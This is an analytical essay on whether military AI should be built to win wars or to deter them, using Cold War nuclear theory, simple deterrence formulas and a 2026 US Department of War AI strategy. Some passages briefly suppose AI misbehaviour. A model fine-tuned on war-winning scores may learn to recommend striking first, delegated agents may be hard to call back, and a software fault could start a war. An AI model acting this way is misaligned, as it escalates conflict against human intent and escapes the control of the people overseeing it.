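# Should Advanced AI Be Built to Deter War or to Win It?

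## Deterrence, warfighting and what it means to optimise AI for either

Military AI includes software that sorts surveillance data, advises commanders, steers drones, and attacks or defends computer networks. The governments that buy this software and the companies that build it disagree about its purpose. Some want systems that would win a war, and expect that rivals won't start one they would lose. Others want systems whose limits and predictable behaviour make war less likely. Strategists have argued over nuclear weapons in similar terms since the 1950s, and people who argue about AI have taken most of their vocabulary from that debate.

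Suppose that two armed forces license the same general-purpose language model from one company. One wants help winning a war, so it uses the model to locate enemy missile launchers, propose strikes and keep ammunition moving. The other wants help preventing a war, so it uses the model to spot preparations for an attack, plan how its own forces would survive one, and look for ways out of a crisis. Much of this work is the same, because both forces need trucks in the right place and a search for missile launchers can serve early warning as well as a first strike. It is therefore not obvious what the company or either force would have to change to make the model suit one purpose better than the other.

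### Threats and the forces behind them

Deterrence means persuading a rival not to act by making it expect a worse result from acting than from refraining. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling observed that military planners traditionally study what an enemy can do, whereas deterrence concerns the enemy's intentions and how to change them. Glenn Snyder had made a similar distinction in 1961. According to Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, Snyder held that deterrence makes an enemy less likely to act, while defence reduces the harm the enemy can do if it acts.

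Snyder also distinguished two ways to deter. Deterrence by punishment threatens painful retaliation after an attack, while deterrence by denial makes an attack unlikely to achieve its aim. Yamashita, adapting a 1959 monograph by Snyder, compares them from the rival's side. The damage threatened under punishment is enormous, but the rival may doubt the threat because carrying it out could bring equally enormous damage in return. Under denial the rival faces less damage, but can be surer of meeting it and can estimate it more easily. Denial can also work without any shooting. *JDN 1/19* (2019), a UK Ministry of Defence doctrine note on deterrence, counts resilience as part of denial because a country that keeps working under attack gives the attacker less to gain.

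Compellence is Schelling's term for using threats or force to make a rival do something, or stop something already begun. He explained how it differs from deterrence with two cars. A driver who parks across the road deters the car behind from advancing, because the other driver must now decide whether to collide. A driver who wants a parked car to move has to approach so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash. Compellence therefore needs a first move and a deadline. It also leaves room for dispute over how much the rival must do before the pressure stops, a problem that deterrence mostly avoids. For example, "Stop where you are" is a clear demand, but "Go back" doesn't specify how far.

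Warfighting means preparing forces to fight and prevail if war comes, rather than only to threaten retaliation. Bernard Brodie wrote in 1959 that the ability to deter differs in important respects from the ability to win, while Colin Gray later argued that a deterrent threat needs a plausible plan for victory behind it. Yamashita describes a "deterrence school" and a "defense school" in the American nuclear debate, each with drawbacks. The deterrence school treated nuclear weapons as unlike any others and relied on mutual vulnerability. This promised steadier relations with the Soviet Union, but left European allies wondering whether the United States would fight a nuclear war for them. The defence school planned for what would happen after deterrence failed. Its plans made the promise to allies more believable, but could also have provoked a surprise attack.

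That dispute centred on counterforce and second-strike capability. Counterforce means attacking a rival's weapons and command systems rather than its cities. A second-strike capability consists of nuclear forces that can survive an attack and still retaliate. Albert Wohlstetter's 1958 RAND paper, *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, criticised planners who thought that matching the enemy's arsenal was enough. One old bomb from an obsolete bomber might destroy a great many modern jets and missiles on the ground, so even a large force deters little if it cannot survive the first strike. Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) illustrates this with the American B-17 bombers in the Philippines in 1941. American planners hoped that bombers ready for quick take-off would deter Japan, but the aircraft stood lined up and exposed, and Japan struck them first. Command systems have to survive as well. RAND's *Objectives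 of the United States Military Posture* makes this a condition of deterring deliberate attack and treats the ability to fight a general war as a separate subject.

Escalation dominance, another term from the period, is the ability to win at the next level of violence, which is meant to deter a rival from escalating. CNA, an American defence research organisation, lists it alongside missile defences and conventional forces stationed abroad as a way to stop a nuclear-armed state from thinking that its arsenal lets it get away with smaller acts of aggression.

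### A decision rule

A small formula shows where these ideas agree and where they conflict. A threat deters a rival when

(1 − q)G − qC < S

G is what the rival expects to gain from attacking, C is the cost of retaliation, q is the chance that the defender carries out the threat, and S is what the rival expects if it refrains. The left side is the value of attacking, since the rival keeps its gain with probability 1 − q and suffers retaliation with probability q. Alexander George and Richard Smoke published a very similar rule in 1974, which Yamashita reproduces. It compares the expected cost and risk of an attack with its expected benefit, which amounts to setting S at zero.

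Suppose G = 10, C = 40 and q = 0.3. Attacking is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 to the rival. If the rival expects nothing bad to happen when it doesn't attack, S is 0, which is better than −5, so it doesn't attack.

Now suppose the rival comes to fear that the other side will strike anyway, and S falls to −8. The threat is as large and believable as before, and attacking is still worth −5. But −5 is better than −8, so the rival attacks, expecting no gain but a smaller loss than if it waited.

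A threat needs an assurance that a rival who refrains will not be attacked anyway. Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken addition "and if you stop I won't". He added that an enemy who expects an attack regardless has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it sooner. Assurances are easier to make credible for deterrent threats than for compellent ones. Each day that the rival stays back and nobody shoots confirms the deterrent assurance, whereas a promise to make no further demands after the rival complies is hard to prove in advance.

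Rearranging the rule shows that a threat deters only if its credibility, q, exceeds (G − S)/(G + C). This threshold is 0.2 when S is 0 and 0.36 when S is −8. The table gives other cases with invented numbers.

| Situation | G | C | q | S | Value of attacking | Rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable threat, rival feels safe | 10 | 40 | 0.3 | 0 | −5 | Refrains |
| Same threat, rival fears a strike | 10 | 40 | 0.3 | −8 | −5 | Attacks |
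| Rival doubts the threat | 10 | 40 | 0.1 | 0 | 5 | Attacks |
| Rival doubts the threat, defences are good | 4 | 40 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 | Refrains |
| Rival fears a strike, defences are good | 4 | 40 | 0.3 | −8 | −9.2 | Refrains |
| Defender gains a counterforce advantage | 10 | 40 | 0.35 | −8 | −7.5 | Attacks |

Good defences lower G. If an invasion that would have been worth 10 will probably fail, its expected value might drop to 4, and then even a threat the rival mostly doubts is enough to deter an attack.

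The last row divides the two camps. A state that gains the ability to destroy its rival's missiles may well become more willing to carry out its threats, because it has less to fear from retaliation, and this raises q. But the same weapons give the rival reason to expect a first strike, which lowers S. In the table, q rises from 0.3 to 0.35, still below the new threshold of 0.36, so deterrence fails even though the threat is more credible. If q had risen to 0.4, attacking would have been worth −10 to the rival, and it would not have attacked. People who think strength deters and people who think it provokes can both accept the formula and still disagree about whether q or S changes more.

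Some forces that look purely defensive raise the same worry. A shield that could stop only a badly organised attack is most useful to a state that has already struck first and destroyed most of the enemy's ability to retaliate. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Another Look at the Importance of Overseas Bases* similarly argues that forces good only at blunting a poorly launched attack may suggest an intent to strike first, unless a strong second-strike capability goes with them.

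In *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, Nakao (2019) asks how a defender should divide a limited budget between denial and punishment. In the model, the defender's probability of winning a war is Dᵐ/(Dᵐ + Aᵐ), where D and A are the defender's and aggressor's denial forces and m is greater than 1. Because m is greater than 1, the stronger side has a disproportionate advantage, so a weak defender's first spending on denial achieves almost nothing. Punishment hurts the aggressor in proportion to what the defender spends on it. The weakest defenders should therefore buy only punishment, middling ones should buy only denial, and the strongest should buy denial up to a ceiling and spend the rest on punishment. In Nakao's numerical example, where A is 2, the best strategy changes at budgets of 1.51 and 2.86. Nakao gives North Korea as an example of the weakest group and Japan as an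 example of the middle one.

In Nakao's model, the defender does not know exactly how much the aggressor values peace, but nothing the defender buys can change that value. This may be a fair simplification for tanks on a border, but it leaves out the most important effect of weapons that threaten a rival's nuclear forces, which is that they can change how much the rival values peace.

The opposite of such a threat is credible restraint, where a state limits its own capabilities or their use in ways a rival has reason to believe will hold. This raises S if the rival does believe it. Schelling thought it hard for a responsible government to look irrational on demand, and just as hard for it to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance.

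Every quantity in the rule is the rival's own estimate, which an outsider may guess badly. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of the same book, says that anyone who wants to use a threat must know what the adversary treasures and what scares him. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, lists religion, ideology, culture and attitudes to risk among the reasons opponents weigh the same costs differently. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* makes a more general objection, invoking Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, against any model that a commander might rely on. The rule still shows which beliefs a given weapon or piece of software might change, though it is no use for predicting whether a particular government will attack.

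### General-purpose models and decision support

Most military AI of the last decade did one job. *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (Davis, 2019) describes Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applied pattern-recognition software to surveillance data, initially to help locate Islamic State fighters. The purpose of such software is easy to state, so a debate about whether it serves winning or deterring at least has a definite subject.

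A general-purpose model, by contrast, is not trained for a single task, and users can adapt it to both civilian and military work. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge collections of text, and the same model can translate a letter, find a flaw in a program or compare two plans for moving a brigade. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, cites the political scientist Michael Horowitz's comparison of AI to electricity rather than nuclear weapons, because AI goes into other capabilities instead of being one itself. She lists military uses that include intelligence analysis, advice to commanders, drones, cyber operations and possibly nuclear command systems, and doubts that one verdict on "military AI" and deterrence could cover them all.

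Decision support is AI that supplies analysis, options or recommendations to people who keep the decision. For example, an officer might ask what a rival's ships are doing near a strait and get two possible explanations, the evidence for each, and a few possible responses. Lonergan counts modelling scenarios and criticising proposed courses of action as decision support, but also includes cases where commanders delegate the decision itself to AI agents, programs that act on their own over many steps. Delegation is better treated separately, because an officer who chooses from a list can still refuse everything on it. The list will still have shaped the choice, especially if time is short and the milder responses are missing.

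### Five places to optimise

Optimising a system means adjusting it to do better by some measure. People can adjust a general-purpose model at five levels, so a claim that a military AI is "built to win" or "built to deter" means little unless we know which level it refers to.

The developer first trains the model by running an enormous amount of data through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts well. Training determines most of what the model can do. The two aims are also hardest to tell apart at this stage, because a model good at logistics, code and geography is useful to both armed forces in the example above.

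Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller scale. Developers show the finished model chosen examples, or score its answers and adjust it towards those that score well. This is optimisation in the literal sense, and what the model learns depends heavily on the choice of score. If a team rewards a model for winning battles in simulated wars, the model may learn to recommend striking first whenever that improves the odds. If the team rewards it only for avoiding war, the model may learn to recommend giving in. A score for deterrence would have to reward both keeping the peace and keeping what the state wants to defend, and deduct points when the rival fears attack.

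The surrounding software is everything engineers connect to the model: its standing instructions, the databases it can search, the tools it can operate and the points at which it must wait for a person's approval. Two forces with identical models can have very different systems if one connects the model to a strike-planning program and the other to its early-warning archive. The approval points directly affect the decision rule. Lonergan argues that autonomy may make a threat more credible, provided the state can get the message across, but may also make reassurance impossible if the state hands decisions to AI agents and cannot easily take them back. These effects would raise q and lower S. A rival has reason to worry even if it is only unsure whether the state could call off its agents.

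Rules of use govern what people may do with the model. They include the developer's terms of service, the contract with the ministry, the law, and a commander's orders about who may consult the model and on what. A government can quickly write or drop such rules without changing the software.

A state's force posture, finally, is the set of weapons it owns, where it keeps them, how ready they are and how it plans to use them. States chose their postures long before AI. *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970* refers to a RAND project that worked through six cases of how two sides might buy and deploy forces over ten years. American objectives in those cases ranged from a second strike for punishment only to a "splendid" first strike, which would leave the enemy almost nothing to retaliate with. A rival would see software for finding mobile missiles quite differently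 at the two ends of that range. If a state has built its missiles and war plans around striking first, fine-tuning its planning model for caution will do little to raise S, because the rival must still take the missiles into account.

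## The case for building AI to win wars

Most people who want AI that can win wars say they want to prevent war. They argue that a rival won't believe a threat unless the state making it could carry it out and survive in acceptable condition. Strategists first developed this argument for nuclear weapons, where it is hardest to accept. Gray and Payne gave the best-known version in *Victory is Possible* (1980), a response to officials in Washington who believed that no country could survive a nuclear war. They replied that such a war could end in many different ways, and that the officials' belief was becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy because it distorted American defence planning.

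### From a suicidal threat to a plan for winning

The argument begins with what a president can do once deterrence has failed. In *Nuclear Strategy*, a 1979 article, Gray wrote that the president could surrender or go ahead without a clear strategy. For much of the 1960s and early 1970s, the declared American response to a Soviet attack included a huge strike on Soviet society. Once deterrence had failed, that strike would have achieved little except revenge, and the Soviet Union could have done the same to American cities.

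America's promises to its allies made the problem worse. Gray explained why in *The Idea of Strategic Superiority* (1982), written for Air Force Magazine. The Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces around the edges of Europe and Asia, so the United States would probably have to escalate to nuclear weapons first, for example after a collapse in West Germany or the Persian Gulf. Before doing so, a president would have to ask, "Am I deterred?" If American cities were open to retaliation, the answer might well be yes, and Soviet leaders could work that out in advance. Payne's tribute after Gray's death, *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control* (2020), quotes Gray's view that the American guarantee had "very low" credibility while the homeland was unprotected.

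Gray and Payne therefore wanted a plan for ending the war on acceptable terms. Michael Krepon, in his Arms Control Wonk post *What's the Objective in a Nuclear War?*, quotes their 1980 objective of defeating the Soviet Union "at a cost that would not prohibit U.S. recovery". This called for counterforce weapons to threaten what the Soviet leadership valued most and destroy part of its ability to retaliate, and defences to limit the damage from whatever got through. In 1982 Gray listed anti-submarine warfare, several layers of missile defence, air defence, civil defence and preparations for recovery, and warned against relying on any one of them.

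In the decision rule, all this is meant to raise q, the chance that the defender carries out its threat. Suppose that a president will fight only if

pL > D

L is the loss the country would suffer by giving in, p is the chance that fighting prevents that loss, and D is the damage the country suffers if it fights. The rival doesn't know L and thinks it equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 100. If p is 0.5 and D is 100, L would have to exceed 200 before the president fought, so q, the chance the rival gives to the president fighting, is 0 and the threat is empty. If defences cut D to 35, the president fights whenever L exceeds 70, and q is 0.3. If better offensive forces then raise p to 0.7, L only has to exceed 50, and q is 0.5. Both 0.3 and 0.5 are above 0.2, the threshold for a rival that feels safe.

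These numbers are invented, but they show how effective the defences must be for the argument to work. Cutting D from 100 to 60 would save an enormous number of lives but leave q at zero. Gray also wanted the defences because they would save lives. Payne says Gray expected them to be imperfect, but thought it irresponsible for a government to choose to leave its people unprotected when it could protect some of them.

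Critics accused Gray of wanting to fight a nuclear war. Payne calls this a complete misreading. He says that Gray's first aim was to prevent nuclear war, that Gray doubted one could be kept limited, and that one of Gray's articles was given a provocative title without his knowledge or approval. Payne was Gray's co-author and friend, not a neutral witness, but Gray's own list of the purposes of strategic superiority gives him some support. Five of its eight items are about deterring the Soviet Union. The last is to wage a general war and win, by which Gray meant that the United States would attain its political objectives and the Soviet Union would not. Gray ends the same article by recommending that America "talk parity while planning to win, if need be". He did want forces built to win, as his critics said, but mainly in order to deter.

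Gray also wanted to use those forces for compellence. He asked how the United States could reverse Soviet gains in a local war if it could not coerce the Soviet Union by dominating nuclear escalation. Forcing an army to leave territory it has taken is harder than persuading it to stay out, and a government with the forces to compel a withdrawal may be tempted to use them in disputes where nobody has attacked.

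One objection is that the plan could not work. In *Victory Is Not Possible*, Beres (1983) argued that plans for nuclear war would deter the Soviet Union no better than the existing strategy did, and that belief in victory ignored the medical evidence on death, injury and disease. If he was right, D could never fall far enough to matter.

Roberts (2020), in *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue*, defends a more modest version. Roberts, a former Pentagon official responsible for nuclear policy, focuses on regional wars against Russia or China. He thinks both countries plan to win such a war by seizing their objective and then threatening to escalate if the United States tries to reverse the result. He argues that the United States needs its own "theory of victory" in reply, which he defines as a plausible set of principles for overcoming an enemy. Following Clausewitz, he says victory comes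 when the enemy's leader decides that continuing is not worth the losses and risk. The United States could bring a leader to that decision without having to destroy Russia or survive a full nuclear exchange. The main task is to remove a rival's confidence that a short war would be worth fighting, which is deterrence by denial.

Roberts also answers objections to the word "victory". Some say that a nuclear war has no winners. He replies that rivals may still believe they can win a limited one, and that somebody has to work out how to change their minds. Others, including the just-war theorist Cian O'Driscoll, worry that playing to win means playing hard, which encourages escalation. Roberts agrees that this is a danger and concludes that any theory of victory must cover how the war ends and what kind of peace follows, a stricter standard than having better weapons. He considers a strategy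 without a stated theory of victory a loose collection of initiatives, and gives "peace through strength" as an example of a general principle that can be mistaken for such a theory.

### The Department of War's AI strategy

On 9 January 2026 the US Secretary of War sent senior Pentagon leaders a six-page strategy for making the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, an "AI-first" warfighting force. He tells the services to ask how they would have designed their procedures and ways of fighting if today's AI had existed, and then to rebuild them accordingly rather than just add AI to existing work. He describes military AI as a race and wants the technology to make American forces "more lethal and efficient".

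Seven projects are supposed to set the pace.

| Area | Project | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Warfighting | Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies find, test and expand new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Warfighting | Agent Network | AI agents help with battle management and decision support, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes |
| Warfighting | Ender's Foundry | Better simulations keep American forces ahead of opponents that use AI |
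| Intelligence | Open Arsenal | Technical intelligence about an enemy leads to new weapons in hours rather than years |
| Intelligence | Project Grant | Deterrence moves from "static postures and speculation" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" |
| Whole department | GenAI.mil | Three million military and civilian staff get access to leading American models, at every level of classification |
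| Whole department | Enterprise Agents | The department learns to build and deploy agents quickly and securely for its internal work |

Each project has one leader and monthly progress reports, and had six months to give its future users a first demonstration. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow soon after.

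The secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment usually means getting a model to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. The secretary doesn't define the word, and because the passage is about how quickly a large organisation adopts technology, he might have meant agreement between offices. If he meant the behaviour of models, he was telling his staff to accept some risk that systems won't do quite what their users want. The metrics he orders in the same paragraph are deployment speed and the length of operational cycles.

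New models are to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release, and a supplier's ability to meet that schedule will be a primary criterion in future purchases. The secretary also tells officials to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation, certification and contracting. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement that isn't set by statute. These rules don't abolish testing, but a team that wants more time to test will have to argue for it against people whom the department judges on speed.

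The other primary purchasing criterion is "objectivity". The secretary objects to "ideological" tuning that stops a model from giving truthful answers, and gave the department's Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to establish benchmarks, but didn't say what they should measure. The military has good reason to want truthful models, because a commander who is misled about enemy strength or civilian casualties may start a war he can't win, or fight one badly. But a model could describe a crisis accurately and still recommend a reckless response, so a high score for truthfulness wouldn't show that its advice was safe. The strategy also requires contracts to permit "any lawful use", the demand behind the department's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

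The strategy contains many orders but very little argument about why rivals would be deterred. A defender could take one from Roberts. A government planning a short regional war has to predict how its opponent will fight. If American forces can change their software and tactics "faster than the enemy can adapt", as the secretary wants, a plan based on last year's exercises may fail, which lowers the gain a rival expects from attacking. AI might also help commanders find targets sooner and intercept more missiles, raising p and lowering D. And carrying out a threat to defeat an invasion wouldn't have to be suicidal, which removes the main weakness of the nuclear version.

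This seems to be the best case for the strategy, and it doesn't depend on AI being a superweapon. A modest improvement would be enough if it made a quick victory look doubtful. However, the comparison with nuclear strategy still applies when the rival has nuclear weapons. Roberts expects those weapons to influence any regional war with Russia or China even if nobody fires one. An American force winning such a war would still have to consider what a losing nuclear power might do, and D could rise sharply just as p approached 1.

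By Roberts's standard, the strategy also lacks a theory of victory. The secretary writes of "dominance", "overmatch" and "war-winning efforts", but doesn't explain how a war would end or what a rival would have to believe to decide against starting one. Classified annexes cover some of the department's AI projects, and a memorandum about buying technology may not be the place to explain Chinese decision-making. But there is some reason to doubt that the explanation exists elsewhere. Roberts quotes a bipartisan commission that reviewed American defence strategy in 2018 and found little agreement among department leaders about "what deterrence means in practice".

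### Project Grant: deterrence or compellence?

The word "deterrence" appears once in the strategy, in the only sentence about Project Grant. The secretary contrasts "static postures and speculation" with "dynamic pressure with interpretable results" but explains neither phrase.

One could read this as a plan for better deterrence. A static posture might mean keeping a fixed number of troops and ships in familiar places, and speculation might mean guessing whether they deter anyone. The department could instead vary its exercises and deployments, use AI to follow how a rival's forces and leaders respond, and keep doing what seems to make the rival more cautious. It lists Project Grant under intelligence rather than warfighting, which fits this reading. Gray's complaint about "massive uncertainty over 'what deters'", which Payne quotes, fits it too. Gray thought deterrence had to take account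 of the particular opponent and dispute, and a system that learned from a rival's reactions might help with that.

But "pressure" better describes compellence. Of Schelling's two drivers, the one parked across the road is deterring the other, and his posture is static. If American forces kept up the pressure on a rival that was already holding back, the rival would have less to lose by attacking, so S in the decision rule would fall.

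"Interpretable results" are also harder to get from deterrence than from compellence. Successful deterrence usually leaves nothing to observe, and a rival that does not attack may never have intended to. If a navy withdraws its ships two days after an American exercise, an analyst can at least record the withdrawal and argue about its cause. Project Grant, like the other six, has to show measurable outcomes and report on them every month. Its managers could therefore start pressing rivals for visible concessions even if they set out to deter, because a month without incident is hard to present as progress.

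One sentence isn't enough to settle whether the department intends deterrence or compellence. A useful test would be whether the pressure eases when the rival does nothing. If it does, the project can fairly be called deterrence. If the pressure continues until the rival gives something up, the project is compellence and needs clear demands and deadlines.

### The companies' case, and Operation Epic Fury

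Some of the department's suppliers make the argument from strength more openly than the secretary does. Palantir, whose data-analysis software the American military uses, promised "a new era of deterrence built on A.I." in 22 points it published in April 2026. Scale AI, which sells data and software for AI systems, has argued for "agentic warfare", in which armed forces hand work to AI agents. The department is moving toward this with its Agent Network project.

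Both companies stand to earn more if the government agrees with them, so their confidence shouldn't count as independent evidence that AI deters. They may still be right, and they may know better than most outsiders what the software can do. Palantir's slogan also leaves out how the software would deter a rival. Nuclear weapons deterred partly because every government could picture what a single bomb would do to a city. Better targeting software has no such obvious consequence, so it would deter a rival only if the rival learned of the advantage and believed it would last.

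Rivals can learn about a military's AI from how it is used in war. American forces reportedly used Claude during Operation Epic Fury, their 2026 campaign against Iran, through Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines surveillance and intelligence data for commanders. Such use shows that a military was willing to rely on a commercial general-purpose model during real operations. It doesn't show that the model made strikes more accurate or shortened the campaign, which would require comparing operations planned with the model to similar ones planned without it.

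The campaign also does not show that AI deters war. The fighting had already begun, so any deterrent effect could only have been on other governments. Some may have concluded that American forces can now find and strike targets faster than they had thought. But the opponent was much weaker than the United States, and these governments could reasonably doubt that the same software would do as well against a state able to jam its communications and attack its data centres.

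### Does strength provoke the rival?

The main objection to these arguments is the security dilemma. A state arms to feel safer, its rival feels less safe and arms too, and both may end up in more danger than before. With the numbers above, this could defeat Gray's argument. Defences that raise q from 0 to 0.3 deter a rival that feels safe, but not if they also lower its S to −8. Raising q to 0.5 would restore deterrence, but only if S stayed above −15. The rival would be most afraid if AI helped to find its retaliatory missiles.

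Krepon believes something like this happened in the Cold War. The Kremlin could frustrate any American attempt to build a war-winning force by building more warheads and making its missiles harder to hit, and he says the number of warheads needed to win, or at least not to lose, reached five digits. He sees the same pattern after 2006, when Keir Lieber and Daryl Press wrote that the United States would probably soon be able to destroy Russia's or China's long-range nuclear forces in a first strike. Russia rebuilt its arsenal once it could afford to, and China added mobile and submarine-launched missiles. Either government might have modernised anyway, so the order of events does not prove that American strength was the cause.

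Gray had rejected the idea that American action and Soviet reaction drove the arms race. Payne describes how Gray, in a 1976 book, traced both countries' weapons programmes to a mixture of motives, of which reacting to the other side was only one. On this view, American restraint would not have produced Soviet restraint. Payne supports this by quoting Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, on the Soviet Union in 1979: "when we build, they build, when we cut, they build".

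Brown's remark is good evidence against expecting a rival to copy one's restraint. It is a much weaker argument for building more, because Brown first acknowledged that the Soviet Union built when America did. If a rival builds whatever happens, arming may keep a state from falling behind, but it won't produce the lasting superiority that Gray's argument depends on. Gray did hope that superiority would discourage the Soviet Union from competing at all, and "to deter Soviet arms race challenges" is the first item on his 1982 list. Brown's description of Soviet behaviour gives little support to that hope.

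The same reply can be made about AI. If China will develop military AI regardless of what the United States does, then American delay gives up an advantage and gains nothing, and the secretary's impatience is easier to understand. But the advantage may not last long, because both sides can update their software. A rival that expects to catch up in a year has some reason to wait, while one that expects to fall further behind has some reason to act sooner. The United States would have to guess which of these a rival expects, and Gray himself insisted that American officials were bad at guessing how foreign leaders calculate. The monthly reports that the secretary ordered will show how quickly his department is adopting AI, but he would need evidence about the rival to learn whether this makes it more cautious or more frightened.

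## The case for building AI for deterrence and restraint

People who want military AI to make war less likely agree that threats are needed and that a rival should expect to suffer if it attacks. But they also want the rival to feel safe if it does not attack, and would accept some loss of fighting power to keep S, the value of refraining in the decision rule, from falling. Most of their reasoning predates military AI and concerns nuclear weapons.

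### A victory not worth having

J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, called it a weapon for aggressors and said surprise and terror were essential to it. Brodie (1946), in *Implications for Military Policy*, answered that this held only if the attacker had no retaliation to fear. An attacker who feared retaliation would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities a few hours or days before losing its own. Even the winner would suffer far more physical destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat, and Brodie thought no victory was worth that.

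Armed forces had existed chiefly to win wars, but Brodie wrote that from then on their "chief purpose must be to avert them". The first step was to make sure that the United States could retaliate after an attack. A good chance of retaliation, or even a belief in one, would be enough, because "the prediction is more important than the fact". Once both sides could retaliate, it would matter relatively little which had more bombs. He therefore put protecting the force ahead of outnumbering the enemy, and observed that a less vulnerable country is a less tempting target.

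This argument depends on C, the damage from retaliation, being enormous. In a small war without nuclear weapons, one side may well win with losses it considers acceptable. Brodie's conclusion applies most directly to AI that affects nuclear forces or helps fight a war that could become nuclear.

### How two sides that want peace can still fight

Brodie worried about a ruler who expects to lose little by aggression. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) considered two sides that would both rather not fight. The paper became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In the book, Schelling (1980) describes a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects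 him to shoot.

Schelling turned this into a game. Peace is worth 1 to each side and a simultaneous attack is worth 0. A side that attacks alone gets h, and its victim gets −h. Each side also has some probability, P, of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. A side that waits can therefore expect (1 − P) − Ph, while one that attacks can expect (1 − P)h. Waiting is better as long as

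P < 1 − h

If h is 0.5, the limit is 0.5. When P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking 0.4, so both sides wait. When P is 0.6, waiting is worth only 0.1 and attacking 0.2, so even a side that wants peace attacks.

In this version of the game, both sides hold back below the limit and attack above it. Neither side's fear increases the other's, so a small danger does not grow into a larger one. A government could therefore make its forces more alarming for years without any visible effect, then cross the limit within a week.

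Schelling's most useful conclusion for the argument about AI is that a state may gain by visibly weakening its own capacity for surprise, or by paying to improve its enemy's alarm system. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth more than peace, with h at 1.2. Both sides then attack even if P is zero. But if attacks achieve surprise only half the time, the expected value of attacking falls to 0.6, and both sides can safely wait while P is below 0.4. Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, since otherwise they can't do business.

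This restraint is self-interested and requires no goodwill towards the enemy. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) called measures against surprise attack compatible with a national military policy, "not a renunciation of it".

### Why planning to destroy the enemy's weapons adds to the danger

American policy in the early 1980s called for forces that could deny the Soviet Union a military advantage at any level of war. In *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, a 1984 book reissued in 2019, Jervis argued that this policy applied pre-nuclear thinking to nuclear weapons. Counterforce, or attacking the enemy's military forces, made sense when defeating those forces protected one's own country, but a nuclear-armed country can lose most of its forces and still destroy the winner's cities. Jervis also thought that any nuclear exchange would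 almost inevitably escalate. Because the Soviet Union faced that risk too, the United States could deter attacks that it lacked adequate means to stop.

Jervis's *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* (1991) explained how counterforce planning could start a war that neither government wanted. In an invented example, each side has 100 missiles with three warheads apiece, and it takes two warheads to destroy a missile on the ground. A side that fires 40 missiles can destroy 60, leaving itself with 60 and its enemy with 40, so a government that judges success by counting surviving weapons has a reason to fire first. If each missile carried only one warhead, firing 40 would destroy only 20, and the attacker would end up with fewer missiles than its enemy. The attacker could not protect its cities in either case, because the victim would still have far more warheads than it needed to destroy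 those cities.

Jervis thought this incentive too weak to matter in calm times but strong enough to be dangerous in a crisis. Better-protected weapons could in principle remove it, but he doubted that anyone could fully protect the command systems, which are fewer and more fragile than the missiles.

Keeny and Panofsky (1981), in *Nuclear weapons in the 1980s*, argued that mutual assured destruction (MAD) was the situation the United States and the Soviet Union were in, and that neither could leave it by choosing different targets. The stockpiles were too large, defences had technical limits, and nobody could be sure of controlling a nuclear war once it began. Critics of MAD found it immoral to hold whole populations hostage and wanted plans for more selective strikes, an approach Keeny and Panofsky called NUTS, for "nuclear utilization target selection". They warned that such plans might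 do harm by making nuclear war look acceptable.

That last point applies to AI too. A planning system might give a president a tidy list of targets and low casualty estimates. If the estimates are wrong, or leave out how the enemy would respond, the president may become more willing to fight even though the war would be no less destructive.

### What to build and what to hold back

A government that accepted these arguments would still want military AI, but would spend its money differently.

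| Use of AI | Choice | Why a rival has less to fear from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Priority | Fewer false alarms lead to fewer attacks by mistake |
| Resilient command | Priority | Leaders who can still give orders after an attack don't have to fire before it lands |
| Defence of forces and networks | Priority | The defender can absorb a first blow and take time to decide |
| Attribution, or working out who made an attack | Priority | The rival is less likely to suffer for something a third party did |
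| Pre-emptive targeting | Hold back | The rival's retaliatory forces remain safe, so it has no need to use them early |
| Machine-speed retaliation | Hold back | People have time to discover an error |
| Delegated launch | Hold back | A software fault can't start a nuclear war by itself |

These choices involve a trade-off. Suppose AI for finding enemy missiles would cut the damage from a nuclear war by 30 per cent, and the chance of such a war without it is 1 per cent a year. The system reduces expected damage only if the yearly chance of war stays below about 1.43 per cent, because 1.43 × 0.7 is roughly 1. Above that, the country is worse off, even though it would suffer less damage if war came. Gray's followers would say the system lowers the chance of war, in which case there would be no trade-off.

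Warning is less straightforward than the table suggests. When Schelling added alarms to his game, he assumed that a side could catch more real attacks only by accepting more false alarms. Each side chose the setting that suited it and ignored the extra danger to the other, so both ended up worse off than with less sensitive alarms. Both did best with no warning system at all if they were equally likely to plan a sneak attack, had to have identical systems, and gained less from a surprise attack than from peace. Better technology helps if it gives fewer false alarms while detecting as many real attacks. An AI system that detected missiles slightly more often but raised many more false alarms could make both countries less safe.

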